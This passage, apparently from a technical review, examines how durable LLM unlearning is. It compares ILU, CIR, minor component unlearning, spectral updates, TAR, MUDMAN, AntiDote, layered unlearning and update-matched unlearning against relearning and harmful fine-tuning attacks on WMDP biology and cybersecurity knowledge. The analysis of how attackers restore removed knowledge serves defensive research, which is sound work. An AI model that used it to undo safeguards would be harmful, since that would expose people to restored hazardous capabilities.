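In the Harry Potter half of MUSE, both methods cut knowledge of the books to zero. Fine-tuning brought it back to between 32 and 38 with NPO and between 14 and 31 with ILU, compared with 59 in the original model. Knowledge from the fan encyclopedia, which the models were supposed to keep, also rose, from 57 to between 63 and 67 with NPO and from 45 to between 56 and 64 with ILU. Sorting news stories doesn't teach a model about Harry Potter, so the fine-tuning must have repaired damage from unlearning.

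In a relearning attack on Zephyr, with 60 samples from the forget set, ILU reduced the loss of forget quality but didn't prevent it. RMU fell from 0.68 to 0.36 without ILU and to 0.54 with it. (Sharpness-aware training held up better in the same test.)

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, retested ILU on Llama 3 with GSM8K as the sample task. ILU again made NPO more resistant both to unrelated fine-tuning and to training on the forget set. The paper shares authors with the original ILU paper, so this is not an independent replication. Fan, Wang and colleagues also warn that methods based on NPO damage a model's free-form writing more than multiple-choice scores indicate. This is consistent with the original paper's examples, where the ILU model continues a text about herpes with strings of slashes and asterisks, unlike a model that never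 learned the biology. It still does so after fine-tuning, so the suppression lasts.

### One sample task, three, or the forget set

Using three sample tasks (GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande) worked no better than using GSM8K alone. This may be partly because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, several tasks make the optimization harder, since the unlearning direction can't conflict with any of them. With NPO, the three-task version also scored lower on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, at 51.7% compared with 55.5% for the GSM8K version.

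Noise could also contribute. The three-task version splits its batch of 48 into 16 problems per task. If the method squares the derivative from a single batch, random variation in that batch adds to the penalty, and it adds three times as much with 16 problems as with 48. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the derivatives from two separate batches. With RMU, though, the two versions differ by only 0.01 in robust accuracy, which is too small to need much explanation.

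According to the theory behind invariant risk minimization, more tasks should help. Each environment adds one condition, and the proof for linear models requires a number of environments that grows with the number of parameters. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two were often enough in practice, but with only one there is nothing for the model to be invariant across. ILU succeeds with one task and does no better with three, which suggests that it doesn't work by the mechanism that inspired it.

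Results across later tasks also suggest that the penalty's effect is not specific to the task it uses. If the penalty worked by making the model insensitive to GSM8K in particular, it should protect best against fine-tuning on GSM8K. But with RMU on Zephyr, robust accuracy was 0.64 after GSM8K and averaged 0.65 over the other five tasks. On the Harry Potter books, the ILU model recovered more after GSM8K than after any other task.

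Wang and colleagues also tried the forget set as the sample task, since a relearning attacker would use it. This version was more durable than plain RMU but less durable than the GSM8K version. They explain that the penalty then conflicts with unlearning, as the formula for q shows. Unlearning lowers the logits of the correct tokens on forget-set text, which makes q positive there. The penalty can reduce q by raising those logits again, which restores the knowledge, or by making all logits on this text more equal, which is compatible with unlearning. The second way may be why this version still helped.

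The penalty's strength has to fall within a narrow range. At μ = 0.05, the model forgot well at first but recovered the knowledge during fine-tuning. Above 0.1, Wang and colleagues warn, the penalty can interfere with forgetting. Yet their appendix reports searching for the best value between 0.1 and 2.0, almost entirely above that level, and Fan and colleagues searched the same range. A developer using ILU on another model would therefore have to search again, and would need a later task to test each value on.

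### Whether the angle explains the durability

There is good evidence that ILU makes unlearning more durable, at least with RMU on WMDP, but much less evidence that it does so by making u and d orthogonal. The paper reports angles only for NPO, with and without the GSM8K penalty, whereas the largest gain in durability was with RMU.

Wang and colleagues also changed the angle only by changing the training objective, which changed everything else about the unlearned model too. The cosine of 0.09 could therefore be a consequence of durability rather than its cause. If ILU leaves less for later training to repair, later training moves the model back along u less, and the cosine rises towards zero.

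That account also has difficulties, because ILU doesn't consistently cause less visible damage. With RMU, the MMLU score was about the same with and without ILU. On the Harry Potter books, ILU damaged retained knowledge more than NPO did, yet the removed knowledge came back less. A third possibility is that seeing mathematics problems during unlearning helps, however they are used. Replacing the penalty with the ordinary GSM8K loss, added to the retain loss, would test this, but the paper's comparisons don't include that control.

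Measuring the cosine and the recovery at several values of μ would show whether the two change together. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model unlearned with plain NPO, without ILU, and remove the part of every step that lies along u, which forces u·d to be zero. If the biology knowledge stayed suppressed, reversal of u would be the cause of its return in ordinary fine-tuning. If the knowledge came back anyway, ILU's protection would have to come from something other than the angle.

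## Keeping unlearning out of widely shared representations

ILU needs at least one sample fine-tuning task. A developer who can't predict later tasks well can use the model's activations instead, since directions that appear in nearly all text will probably appear in the later data too. Two methods try to keep unlearning out of those directions. *Collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR) filters each weight update, and *minor component unlearning* (MCU) changes the forget loss.

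### Finding the shared directions

Both methods rely on principal component analysis. Take a layer's activations x on many tokens, subtract their average μ, and compute the covariance matrix

$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^{\top}\big]=\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,v_kv_k^{\top}.$$

The *principal components* v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors, and σ_k² is the variance of the activations along v_k. Xiao and colleagues call the high-variance components dominant and the rest minor. They analyze the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's *MLPs* (multi-layer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that process each token separately and probably store much of the model's factual knowledge. Each output has 4,096 components, but the first few account for most of the variance.

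Later training acts fastest along directions where activations are large. To see why, take a single linear layer with a squared-error loss and change its weights by s·avᵀ, where a and v are unit vectors. The curvature of the loss along this change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot x)^2\big]=v^{\top}Cv+(\mu\cdot v)^2.$$

In the quadratic model of fine-tuning, an unlearning update decays as e^(−λt), so it disappears soonest along directions where the curvature λ, which is the average squared activation, is largest. The curvature depends on the mean activation μ as well as the variance. If activations along a direction have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the variance is only 1 but the curvature is 10² + 1² = 101. Principal components alone would miss that direction, so CIR and MCU both remove the mean as an extra component.

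Dominant directions are a good proxy for later training only if the later text has similar dominant directions. This is likely for features such as grammar and common words, but less certain when the later data is as unusual as protein sequences.

### How CIR filters an update

Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang proposed CIR in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). They started from the earlier observation that unlearning a fact can spill over to facts that merely look similar. In a small Llama model, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, judging by the cosine between the two updates. For facts about what salt and diamond contain, the figure was about 10%.

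As a toy example, suppose the activation is (9, 1, 0) for the French fact and (9, 0, 1) for the Spanish fact, where the first number stands for everything the two sentences share. An update built from the French activation changes the layer's output for the Spanish fact 99% as much (81/82) as for the French fact. If you remove the first component before forming the update, the effect on the Spanish fact drops to zero.

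CIR does this for every MLP it trains:

1. Run the model on the forget set and record each MLP's input activations x and error signals δ, without changing any weights.
2. Compute the mean and principal components of the activations, and separately those of the error signals.
3. Go through the forget set again. For each batch, subtract the part of x along the mean, then the parts along the top 24 components. Do the same to δ with its top 36.
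4. Change the weights by −η times the product of the filtered δ and the filtered x, and optionally train on some retained text.
5. After each pass through the forget set, recompute the components, because they drift as the model changes.

Sondej and Yang got the best results by computing the components on the forget set itself. Performance was about the same with anywhere from 12 to 48 components for both activations and error signals. Removing only the mean worked poorly.

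CIR can filter the updates of any forget loss, and Sondej and Yang pair it with one they call *MLP Breaking*:

$$L_{\text{MLP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{m_\theta\cdot m_0}{n^2}\right)\right].$$

Here m_θ is an MLP's current output for a forget-set token, m₀ is its original output, and n is the average length of the original outputs. The loss reaches zero once the current output is orthogonal to the original one. This is another sense of orthogonality, and it places no condition on later training.

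### What CIR achieved

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's T/V test. They kept 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP that had short answers and that the model answered better than chance. GPT-4.1 wrote three plain sentences about each question as the forget set. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the competing methods a 3% rise because none had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point at 0.1%.

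CIR's reduction in accuracy after retraining was 80 times that of the best competitor on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the competitors' reductions were close to zero. A comparison on cybersecurity, with the same limit on damage for every method, is more informative. Accuracy after retraining was 57.2% with an earlier loss called Circuit Breakers, 43.7% with the same loss and CIR, and 37.4% with MLP Breaking and CIR. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding CIR. CIR also needed little compute, about two seconds on one GPU per biology fact.

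Sondej and Yang's account of why it works is close to the repair explanation. In 50 unlearning runs, retraining never restored accuracy above the level it had reached during unlearning when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Any forgetting beyond that point was reversible. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so it needs to be confirmed on new runs. But it fits a separate result, in which letting CIR do ten times as much damage made the unlearning only slightly more durable.

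Part of the remaining recovery may come from retraining teaching the model to guess better, rather than from knowledge. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. But there were only seven other questions, so the 14% represents just one of them.

CIR treats common representations as irrelevant to what is being unlearned, which is reasonable for facts. It would fail for a tendency such as deceptiveness, which Sondej and Yang expect to involve representations found in many texts, because it would filter out the representations it was meant to unlearn.

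### Alternatives that failed

Before projecting out whole directions, Sondej and Yang tried filtering individual weights. They used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to predict which weights would disrupt the Spanish fact. After this filtering, the disruption was still 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the French fact. Because an update is a product of activations and error signals, disruption runs along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. Removing those rows and columns cut the figure to 5%. Projecting out directions worked even better, since a single entry of an activation often helps encode several unrelated things.

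Losses that act on the model's final outputs were less thorough. The best of them strongly suppressed the model's ability to state the removed answers but not its ability to recognize them in multiple-choice questions. Circuit Breakers minimizes the cosine similarity between old and new activations, which did more damage than minimizing their inner product. A model can lower the cosine similarity just by adding a large random vector to its activations.

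Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) list many earlier failures in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, whose method trains against a simulated attacker. Some tried to block relearning directly by making its gradients vanish. In one, they made each neuron's outgoing weights orthogonal to the error signal flowing back into the MLP, so that the neuron's activation no longer affected the loss and training could not work through it. Simpler methods based on ordinary gradients outperformed this. They also outperformed deleting the neurons most active on the forget set, and allowing only updates that shrink weights or activations. The tests mostly tried one technique at a time to remove the ability to write Python from a model with 14 million weights, so some of the failures might not carry over to larger models.

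### Minor component unlearning

Xiao and colleagues measured directly what CIR takes for granted, that later training restores the dominant directions first. Let h₀, h_u and h_r be the activations for the same token in the original, unlearned and relearned models. For each principal component they compute

$$\text{change}_k=\frac{|(h_u-h_0)\cdot v_k|}{\sum_j|(h_u-h_0)\cdot v_j|},\qquad \text{recovery}_k=\frac{(h_u-h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u-h_0)\cdot v_k}.$$

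If unlearning moves the activations by 10 along one component and by 1 along another, and relearning moves them back by 9.5 and 0.2, the change ratios are 91% and 9%, and the recovery ratios are 95% and 20%. Unlearning changed mostly the dominant components. After unlearning by gradient ascent, relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor components. The pattern was the same for NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, and for unlearning with LoRA.

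The change ratios are less informative than the recovery ratios. Shrinking every activation 10% of the way towards the average would also change the dominant components most, because they start out larger.

MCU removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k,\qquad v_0=\mu/\lVert\mu\rVert.$$

With RMU, the loss pushes P(h), rather than h, towards the random target. With MLP Breaking, the loss uses the inner product of P(m_θ) and P(m₀). Changes along the dominant components therefore no longer lower the loss. Xiao and colleagues compute these components once, using the original model on the forget set.

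The formula removes the whole subspace only if the mean is orthogonal to the other components, and nothing guarantees that. In two dimensions, with v₀ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), every vector should become zero, but the formula turns (1, 0) into (−0.36, −0.48). Making the vectors orthogonal first would fix this.

### The predicted recovery

Xiao and colleagues also derive a formula for how much of the change along each component comes back after T steps of relearning:

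$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T}.$$

This is the earlier decay formula with variance in place of curvature, so brief relearning should reverse nearly all of the change along dominant components but very little along minor ones.

The derivation makes four main assumptions. First, the activations respond linearly to changes in the weights, which requires that the weights have changed little. Second, a training step on one text shifts the activations on all other texts by the same amount, with no direction favoured. Third, the attacker's data has the same dominant directions as the forget set. Fourth, the relearning gradients are larger along those directions, in proportion to the variance.

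The last step of the proof is the weakest because it infers the speed of recovery from the size of the gradients, which works only if squared gradients also measure curvature. This is roughly true for a language model's usual loss near a minimum, but an unlearned model may be far from one. If an attacker instead minimized the squared distance between the current and original activations, the same assumptions would predict equal recovery in every direction.

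Xiao and colleagues tried that attack, and MCU still helped, although the derivation doesn't predict that it would. On the cybersecurity questions, the attack raised accuracy from 19.1% to 35.8% with MLP Breaking and CIR, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% when they added MCU.

Their appendix has a more convincing argument, which concerns CIR. It approximates the curvature of the relearning loss for a change in one weight matrix as

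$$\lambda_{ij}=\alpha_i\,\beta_j,$$

where α_i is the average squared activation along input direction i and β_j is the average squared error signal along output direction j, both on the attacker's data. Suppose α is 100 or 1 and β is 10 or 0.1. The four curvatures are then 1,000, 10, 10 and 0.1, and an update reaches the flattest direction only by avoiding the large value on both sides. CIR filters both sides. (It takes its error signals from the unlearning loss, though, and those may not point the same way as the attacker's.)

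This also suggests why MCU might do little without CIR. MCU changes which outputs the loss targets, but ordinary training still computes each weight update from unfiltered input activations, in which the shared directions dominate.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Xiao and colleagues used the same WMDP questions as Sondej and Yang, along with Years, a set of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives to the correct option, and chance is 25%. Each cell shows accuracy on V before and after retraining on T.

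| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6% | 26.7 → 49.8% | 33.0 → 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9% | 28.0 → 48.7% | 30.8 → 54.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5% | 27.9 → 47.6% | 30.7 → 37.4% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3% | 32.2 → 39.5% | 31.7 → 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8% | 29.9 → 58.8% | 27.0 → 51.5% |
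| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0% | 29.1 → 57.5% | 29.0 → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2% | 22.1 → 29.7% | 32.7 → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6% | 22.8 → 26.4% | 25.9 → 30.9% |

Adding MCU lowered accuracy after retraining in all 12 comparisons. Without CIR, the effect was small on WMDP, such as 0.7 points for RMU on cybersecurity, and larger only for RMU on Years. With CIR, it ranged from 3.3 to 8.5 points. CIR made a much bigger difference when paired with MLP Breaking, cutting cybersecurity accuracy after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%. It also greatly reduced the damage to general knowledge. The RMU model scored 52.8% on MMLU without CIR and 64.1% with it, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

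Xiao and colleagues emphasize the *relearning gap*, which is accuracy after retraining minus accuracy before it. This gap can make a method look better because it forgot less to begin with. On cybersecurity, MCU cut the gap for MLP Breaking with CIR from 17.0 to 5.7 points, a drop of 11.3 points, or two thirds. But 5.7 points of that drop come from starting at 25.9% accuracy instead of 20.2%. Since 20.2% is below the 25% expected from chance, the model was avoiding correct answers, and the first 4.8 points it regained only brought it back to guessing. With MCU, accuracy above chance after retraining fell from 12.2 to 6.6 points, a drop of just under half.

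The gap can also stay almost the same when MCU improves unlearning. For another model, Qwen3-8B, the gap on Years was 1.1 points without MCU and 0.8 with it, but MCU lowered accuracy after retraining from 40.6% to 30.9%. The model without MCU had little to regain because it had forgotten much less.

To deal with this, Xiao and colleagues also compared versions of the model that had nearly equal accuracy before retraining. MCU still lowered accuracy after retraining, from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology, though it needed about twice as many unlearning steps on cybersecurity.

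The evaluation sets are small. V holds a fifth of the questions, or about 41 on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so the 3.3-point gain on biology amounts to about one question. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any one difference. MCU is also not always the best addition to CIR. The lowest cybersecurity figure in the full results, 28.5%, came from MLP Breaking with CIR and sharpness-aware training, which favors flat regions of the loss.

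### Removing other directions instead

If MCU worked only by restricting the loss, the choice of which directions to remove shouldn't matter. Xiao and colleagues tested this by removing the same number of directions, either from the middle of the ranking or at random, with MLP Breaking and CIR in every case.

| Directions removed | WMDP-Cyber after retraining | WMDP-Bio after retraining |
|---|---|---|
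| None (CIR alone) | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Top (MCU) | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| Middle | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |

Removing the top directions helped but removing random ones did not, which supports the claim that the dominant directions are special. However, the control matches only the number of directions removed, not their share of the activation variance. Thirty-two random directions out of 4,096 hold on average less than 1% of the variance, so removing them hardly changes the loss. The top directions hold most of the variance, and removing them might help partly by making the remaining task harder, so that the model has to change more.

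On cybersecurity, removing the mean and one component achieved nearly the whole gain (32.4%). On biology, the same choice gave 36.7%, worse than not using MCU at all, while removing 4 to 32 directions gave 24.2% to 26.4%. Not removing the mean raised the biology figure to 35.4% but made almost no difference on cybersecurity. The mean seems to matter, as the curvature formula suggests, but differences this large on 29 questions are hard to interpret.

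### Removed facts or separately hidden ones

Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss surviving knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network. CIR and MCU come close to this by design, since they push unlearning into directions specific to individual facts.

Xiao and colleagues argue that relearning can't rebuild minor components even with unlimited training, because these components hold details specific to one text and the gradients from different texts cancel out. If so, training on the facts in T wouldn't restore the facts in V, whether they had been removed from the model or only suppressed. A low score on V after retraining on T would then show that suppression of one fact survives training on others, but not that the fact is gone.

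There is some reason to suspect that the unlearning only hides the facts. When Sondej and Yang compared updates across languages, the English update for the capital of France overlapped only 16% with the Russian one and 4% with the Portuguese one. They conclude that unlearning would have to cover other languages separately. They compared unfiltered updates, and filtering out what texts have in common might reduce the overlap further. A better test would be to ask the unlearned model for the facts in V in other languages, or to measure whether it relearns them faster than a model that never knew them.

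The distinction matters less to a developer worried about ordinary fine-tuning. Suppression that survives training on other hazardous facts should usually survive training on school mathematics too, though neither group tested this in its main experiments.

### Do spectral updates work for the same reason?

A different line of work changes the optimizer instead of the loss. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, start from the singular value decomposition of a layer's gradient:

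$$G=\sum_i s_i\,a_ib_i^{\top}.$$

Each term pairs an input direction b_i with an output direction a_i, and the singular value s_i gives its strength. Plain gradient descent moves the weights furthest along the strongest terms. The spectral update sets every s_i to 1, so it moves the weights equally far along every term. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Choi and colleagues approximate it with existing optimizers, and SOAP did best.

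To test relearning, they had the model unlearn 10% of the TOFU data and then fine-tuned it on a tenth of that portion. They measured how much of an answer the model had to be given before it could complete the rest. The model recovered less after spectral unlearning than after unlearning with AdamW, whether the method was gradient difference, NPO or RMU.

The quadratic model gives a reason to expect this. In the earlier example, with curvatures 10 and 0.1 and t = 0.5, 48% of the update (1, 1) survived. Like a spectral update, (1, 1) moves the weights equally far in both directions. If ordinary gradient descent moved the weights by (10, 1) instead, only 1.6% of the update would survive. An update that avoided the sharp direction completely would keep 95%. On this account, spectral updates are a milder version of CIR that makes the shared directions a smaller part of the update instead of removing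 them.

Choi and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that, with RMU, the spectral update moved forget-set activations further from their original values, and suggest that larger shifts take more fine-tuning to undo. They don't report which principal components changed or recovered, so the results fit both explanations. The comparison with the baseline is also hard to interpret because AdamW already evens out step sizes across individual weights, and TOFU is a limited test of durability.

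Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, make the opposite choice and keep only the strongest terms of the gradient, because the gradient combines forgetting and retention and a weak term can mean that the two nearly cancel. If forgetting pulls by 5 along some direction and retention by −4.9, the total is only 0.1, but any movement along that direction helps one goal and hurts the other. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the model trained without the weak terms differed from one retrained without the forget set by an average of 1.10 points, compared with 1.21 for the best earlier method.

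That comparison measures accuracy and privacy without any later training, so it doesn't contradict the case for minor components. The strongest terms of a gradient also may not match the dominant components of the activations. But if they mostly match, then under the shared-direction account, Bai and colleagues' method should be less durable than ordinary unlearning.

Choi and colleagues could test this by extending an experiment in which they raise the singular values to a power p. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary gradient, and p = 0 gives the spectral update. The model kept more of its other abilities as p fell, but they didn't report relearning at each value. If shared directions explain the durability, recovery should fall steadily as p falls, even among models whose activations have moved equally far.

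## Training against simulated later updates

CIR and MCU rely on a guess about which directions later training will use. A developer with enough computing power can instead run some of that training during unlearning and see what comes back. The methods that do this share a loop:

1. Copy the current model.
2. Fine-tune the copy, as an attacker or a customer might.
3. Measure the forget loss on the fine-tuned copy, which is high if the knowledge has returned.
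4. Change the original model so that the same fine-tuning would leave this loss lower.
5. Repeat, because the changed model will respond differently to fine-tuning.

The loop comes from *meta-learning*, which usually has the opposite aim of finding a starting point from which a model learns new tasks quickly.

### More than orthogonality

Suppose the simulated fine-tuning is a single step of size η down a gradient g, so that d = −ηg. The forget loss afterwards is

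$$F(\theta-\eta g)\approx F(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla F\cdot g.$$

The loop lowers the whole expression, so it keeps increasing ∇F·g past zero, even though orthogonal gradients would be enough to keep the knowledge suppressed under the earlier gradient condition. When ∇F·g is positive, the fine-tuning itself suppresses the knowledge further. With η = 0.1 and g = (2, −1), a forget gradient of (1, 2) is orthogonal to g, so a fine-tuning step leaves the forget loss unchanged. A forget gradient of (2, 1) has an inner product of 3 with g, so the same step lowers the forget loss by 0.3.

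The gradients ∇F and g can't be made to agree for every attack. Suppose the attacker trains on the forget set to lower the model's error E, and the forget loss F is −E. Then ∇F·g = −‖g‖², and the loop minimizes F + η‖g‖². For a given η, it can reduce the second term only by shrinking the attacker's gradient g, which slows relearning but may slow other learning too.

Step 4 is expensive to do exactly, because changing the model also changes g. Most methods take a shortcut: they measure the forget gradient on the fine-tuned copy and apply it directly to the original. For small η that gradient is

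$$\nabla F(\theta-\eta g)\approx\nabla F-\eta\,(\nabla^2F)\,g,$$

which is the gradient of F − η∇F·g with g held fixed. The shortcut therefore still rewards agreement, but only by turning the forget gradient towards the attacker's. In the case where F = −E, it keeps exactly half of the effect.

### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) uses this loop to protect language models against attackers who have the weights. Its method, *TAR* (tampering attack resistance), starts from a model that has already undergone ordinary unlearning. In each round, it samples several attacks, fine-tunes a copy of the model with each, and averages the forget gradients from the attacked copies. It also adds a retain loss, computed on the unattacked model, which keeps outputs and internal activations on harmless text close to what they were.

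The results depended heavily on the choice of forget loss. When the loss rewarded raising the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make that error rise sharply for the first few steps of the attack, but it stayed low at later steps. TAR instead maximizes the *entropy* of the copy's predictions, which spreads the probabilities as evenly as possible. With this loss, entropy eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

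Tamirisa and colleagues tried up to 26 attacks and reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi and colleagues later overturned conclusions from that evaluation by changing the attack's random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data.

Zloczower and colleagues then tested six other defences, two of which also simulate a harmful training step, by fine-tuning the defended models on harmful answers for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Any rise counted, however small, but the average rise was large, at 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test measured how readily the models answered harmful requests, not whether they regained removed knowledge. Simulating a fixed number of steps during training does not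 directly train the model to resist the steps after that.

TAR, though slow, did as well as ILU in an easier test, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six ordinary tasks.

| Method | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Average robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 15 minutes |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 7,442 minutes |
| NPO with ILU | 0.73 | 0.70 | 118 minutes |

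TAR took about five days to achieve what ILU achieved in two hours. Its simulated attacks added no further protection against ordinary fine-tuning. However, the comparison did not include attacks that use hazardous data, the kind TAR trains against.

### Masking disruptive updates

MUDMAN, from Sondej and colleagues, reduces the computation the loop needs. It keeps a single attacked copy, trains it on the forget set one step at a time, and updates the original model after every step. It occasionally replaces the copy with a fresh one. Sondej and colleagues also tried several copies at once, but this worked no better than one copy given the same total computing time, perhaps because all the copies learn much the same things.

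They suggest that an attacked copy helps because ordinary unlearning may only switch off the parts of the network that hold the knowledge, and gradients can't reach those parts while they are inactive. Fine-tuning the copy switches them back on, so unlearning can continue.

The main novelty is *disruption masking*, the sign rule mentioned earlier, which changes a weight only if its forget and retain gradients have the same sign. If the forget gradient is (3, −2, 1) and the retain gradient is (1, 1, 2), the masked gradient is (3, 0, 1). A method that only removed conflict between whole gradients would have kept the −2, because the inner product of the two gradients is positive (3).

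Every term in the inner product of the masked gradient and the retain gradient is zero or positive. So if an unlearning step and a step of later training on retained text start from the same weights and both use plain gradient descent, the inner product of the two steps is never negative. This meets Wang and colleagues' sign test for resilience, but only for individual steps.

MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40% at making models with 14 million to one billion weights unlearn either Python or biology. The comparison left out TAR's initial unlearning step, so it is weak evidence about the full method. Most of the improvement came from masking. Simulating an attacker usually helped too, but it made no difference when the researchers tried to remove a tendency towards cruel answers. CIR, a later method by two of the same researchers, does not simulate an attacker.

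The absolute results probably overstate MUDMAN's durability. For each method, an automated search used hundreds of trials to find the settings that did best after a fixed relearning attack, and the final scores came from the same attack. The comparison between methods is still fair, but a real attacker could choose a different attack.

### Generating the attack

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second network that produces harmful updates directly. This network reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and outputs a LoRA update meant to make the model comply. Training alternates between the attacking network, which learns to produce more damaging updates, and the model, which learns to give safe answers with those updates applied. The model also trains on general tasks without the harmful updates.

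If the attacking network could produce any update of length r, the worst one would raise the forget loss by about r‖∇F‖. The only defence would be to flatten the loss, since only a zero gradient is orthogonal to every direction. AntiDote's requirement is weaker because its attacking network can produce only low-rank updates of the kind it has learned to make.

AntiDote protects a model's refusal of harmful requests, so its results bear only indirectly on unlearning. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on data that was one fifth harmful. On the largest, Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, 9.8% of the AntiDote model's answers to test prompts were harmful, compared with 33.0% for TAR and 44.2% for a model with ordinary safety training. Its accuracy on the harmless part of the task was 95.3%, slightly above the other two, so it had still learned the task. AntiDote's advantage was often much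 smaller over the strongest competitor, Booster, which penalizes how much a simulated harmful training step helps the attacker. Booster's rate of harmful answers was 13.5% on the same Gemma model and 9.6% on Aya Expanse 8B, slightly below AntiDote's 9.8% on Aya.

### Unlearning in stages

A developer can also prepare for partial relearning without simulating it. *Layered unlearning*, which Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose, splits the forget set into parts called folds. With three folds A, B and C, it proceeds as follows:

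| Stage | Unlearn | Retain, along with the usual retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A, B and C | Nothing more |

Qian and colleagues believe that ordinary unlearning creates one mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set, so relearning any part of the set disables that mechanism for the rest. Staged unlearning should create several mechanisms. The first has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so it should survive when an attacker relearns B or C.

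We can also see this geometrically. After stage 1, the model knows B and C but not A. An attacker who relearns B and C can reverse the updates from stages 2 and 3 and return close to that model, with A still suppressed. No stage produced a model that knew A but not B, so an attacker who relearns A has no earlier model to return to in which B is still suppressed.

A small two-dimensional classifier with two folds behaved this way. Relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning and to 30% after layered unlearning. Layering didn't help in the other direction, where relearning A restored accuracy on B to 93% with ordinary unlearning and 96% with layering. Layering protected a tiny language model in both directions, but less strongly, with accuracy on the other fold reaching about 52% with layering and 77% without it.

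On Zephyr-7B, layering made RMU more durable, again mostly in one direction. Relearning B restored C but not A. A developer using layered RMU should therefore put the most dangerous material in the first fold. Layering had a weaker and more symmetrical effect on SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

Much of this protection applied to attackers who train on multiple-choice questions. When Qian and colleagues instead trained on ordinary text about the same material, accuracy rose by a further 5% on average for plain RMU. For layered RMU, it rose by 10% when the attacker relearned later folds and the test covered earlier ones, the case where layering had helped most.

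### Why low relearning can mean less learning

A model can resist relearning just because it learns badly in general, as may be true of one of the ILU models. Training against simulated attacks can encourage this, because shrinking the attacker's gradient lowers the forget loss after an attack, and the weights involved also serve other tasks. TAR and AntiDote both add a loss to protect general abilities, but they compute it on the model before any simulated update. That loss measures only what the model can already do, so it doesn't penalize a model for hardly responding to further training.

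*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li et al., October 2026) addresses this problem. Its method, *update-matched unlearning* (UMU), checks general abilities after the simulated update by comparing the defended model's predictions on retained text with those of a reference model. Using the unlearned model before the update as the reference would treat every change in these predictions as damage, even though any update changes some of them.

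To see the effect, let q₀ be the unlearned model's predicted probabilities before the update d, q_d its probabilities after it, and p the defended model's probabilities after the same update. If the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, its gradient with respect to the defended model's logits is p minus the reference. With the old reference this is

$$p-q_0=(p-q_d)+(q_d-q_0).$$

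The first term is the difference the defence makes. The second is the change the update would have caused without the defence. Suppose the update raises the probability of a correct word from 60% to 80% in both models. The old reference then gives a gradient of 0.2, which pushes the probability back down. If the reference model receives the update too, the gradient is zero.

A small step down the retention loss changes the loss on a new task in proportion to −g_R·g_T, where g_R and g_T are the gradients of the retention and new-task losses. Li and colleagues measured the cosine of these gradients at 21 points during one run. With the old reference it was always negative, so each retention step made the new task harder to learn. With the matched reference it was close to zero, so the retention steps were nearly orthogonal to the new task's gradient.

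One weakness of the argument is that the simulated updates come from relearning the removed answers, so they may not improve predictions on retained text. Some of the change that the matched reference permits may therefore be real damage. The matched reference does ensure that the defended model responds to an update on retained text much as an undefended one would.

### How update-matched unlearning works

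UMU starts from a model that another method has already unlearned, with weights θ₁, and learns an additional change e in the form of a LoRA update. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the defended model, θ₁ + e, and fine-tune the copy on removed answers for 20 steps with a separate LoRA update.
2. Record the weight change d_k after k = 5, 10 and 20 steps.
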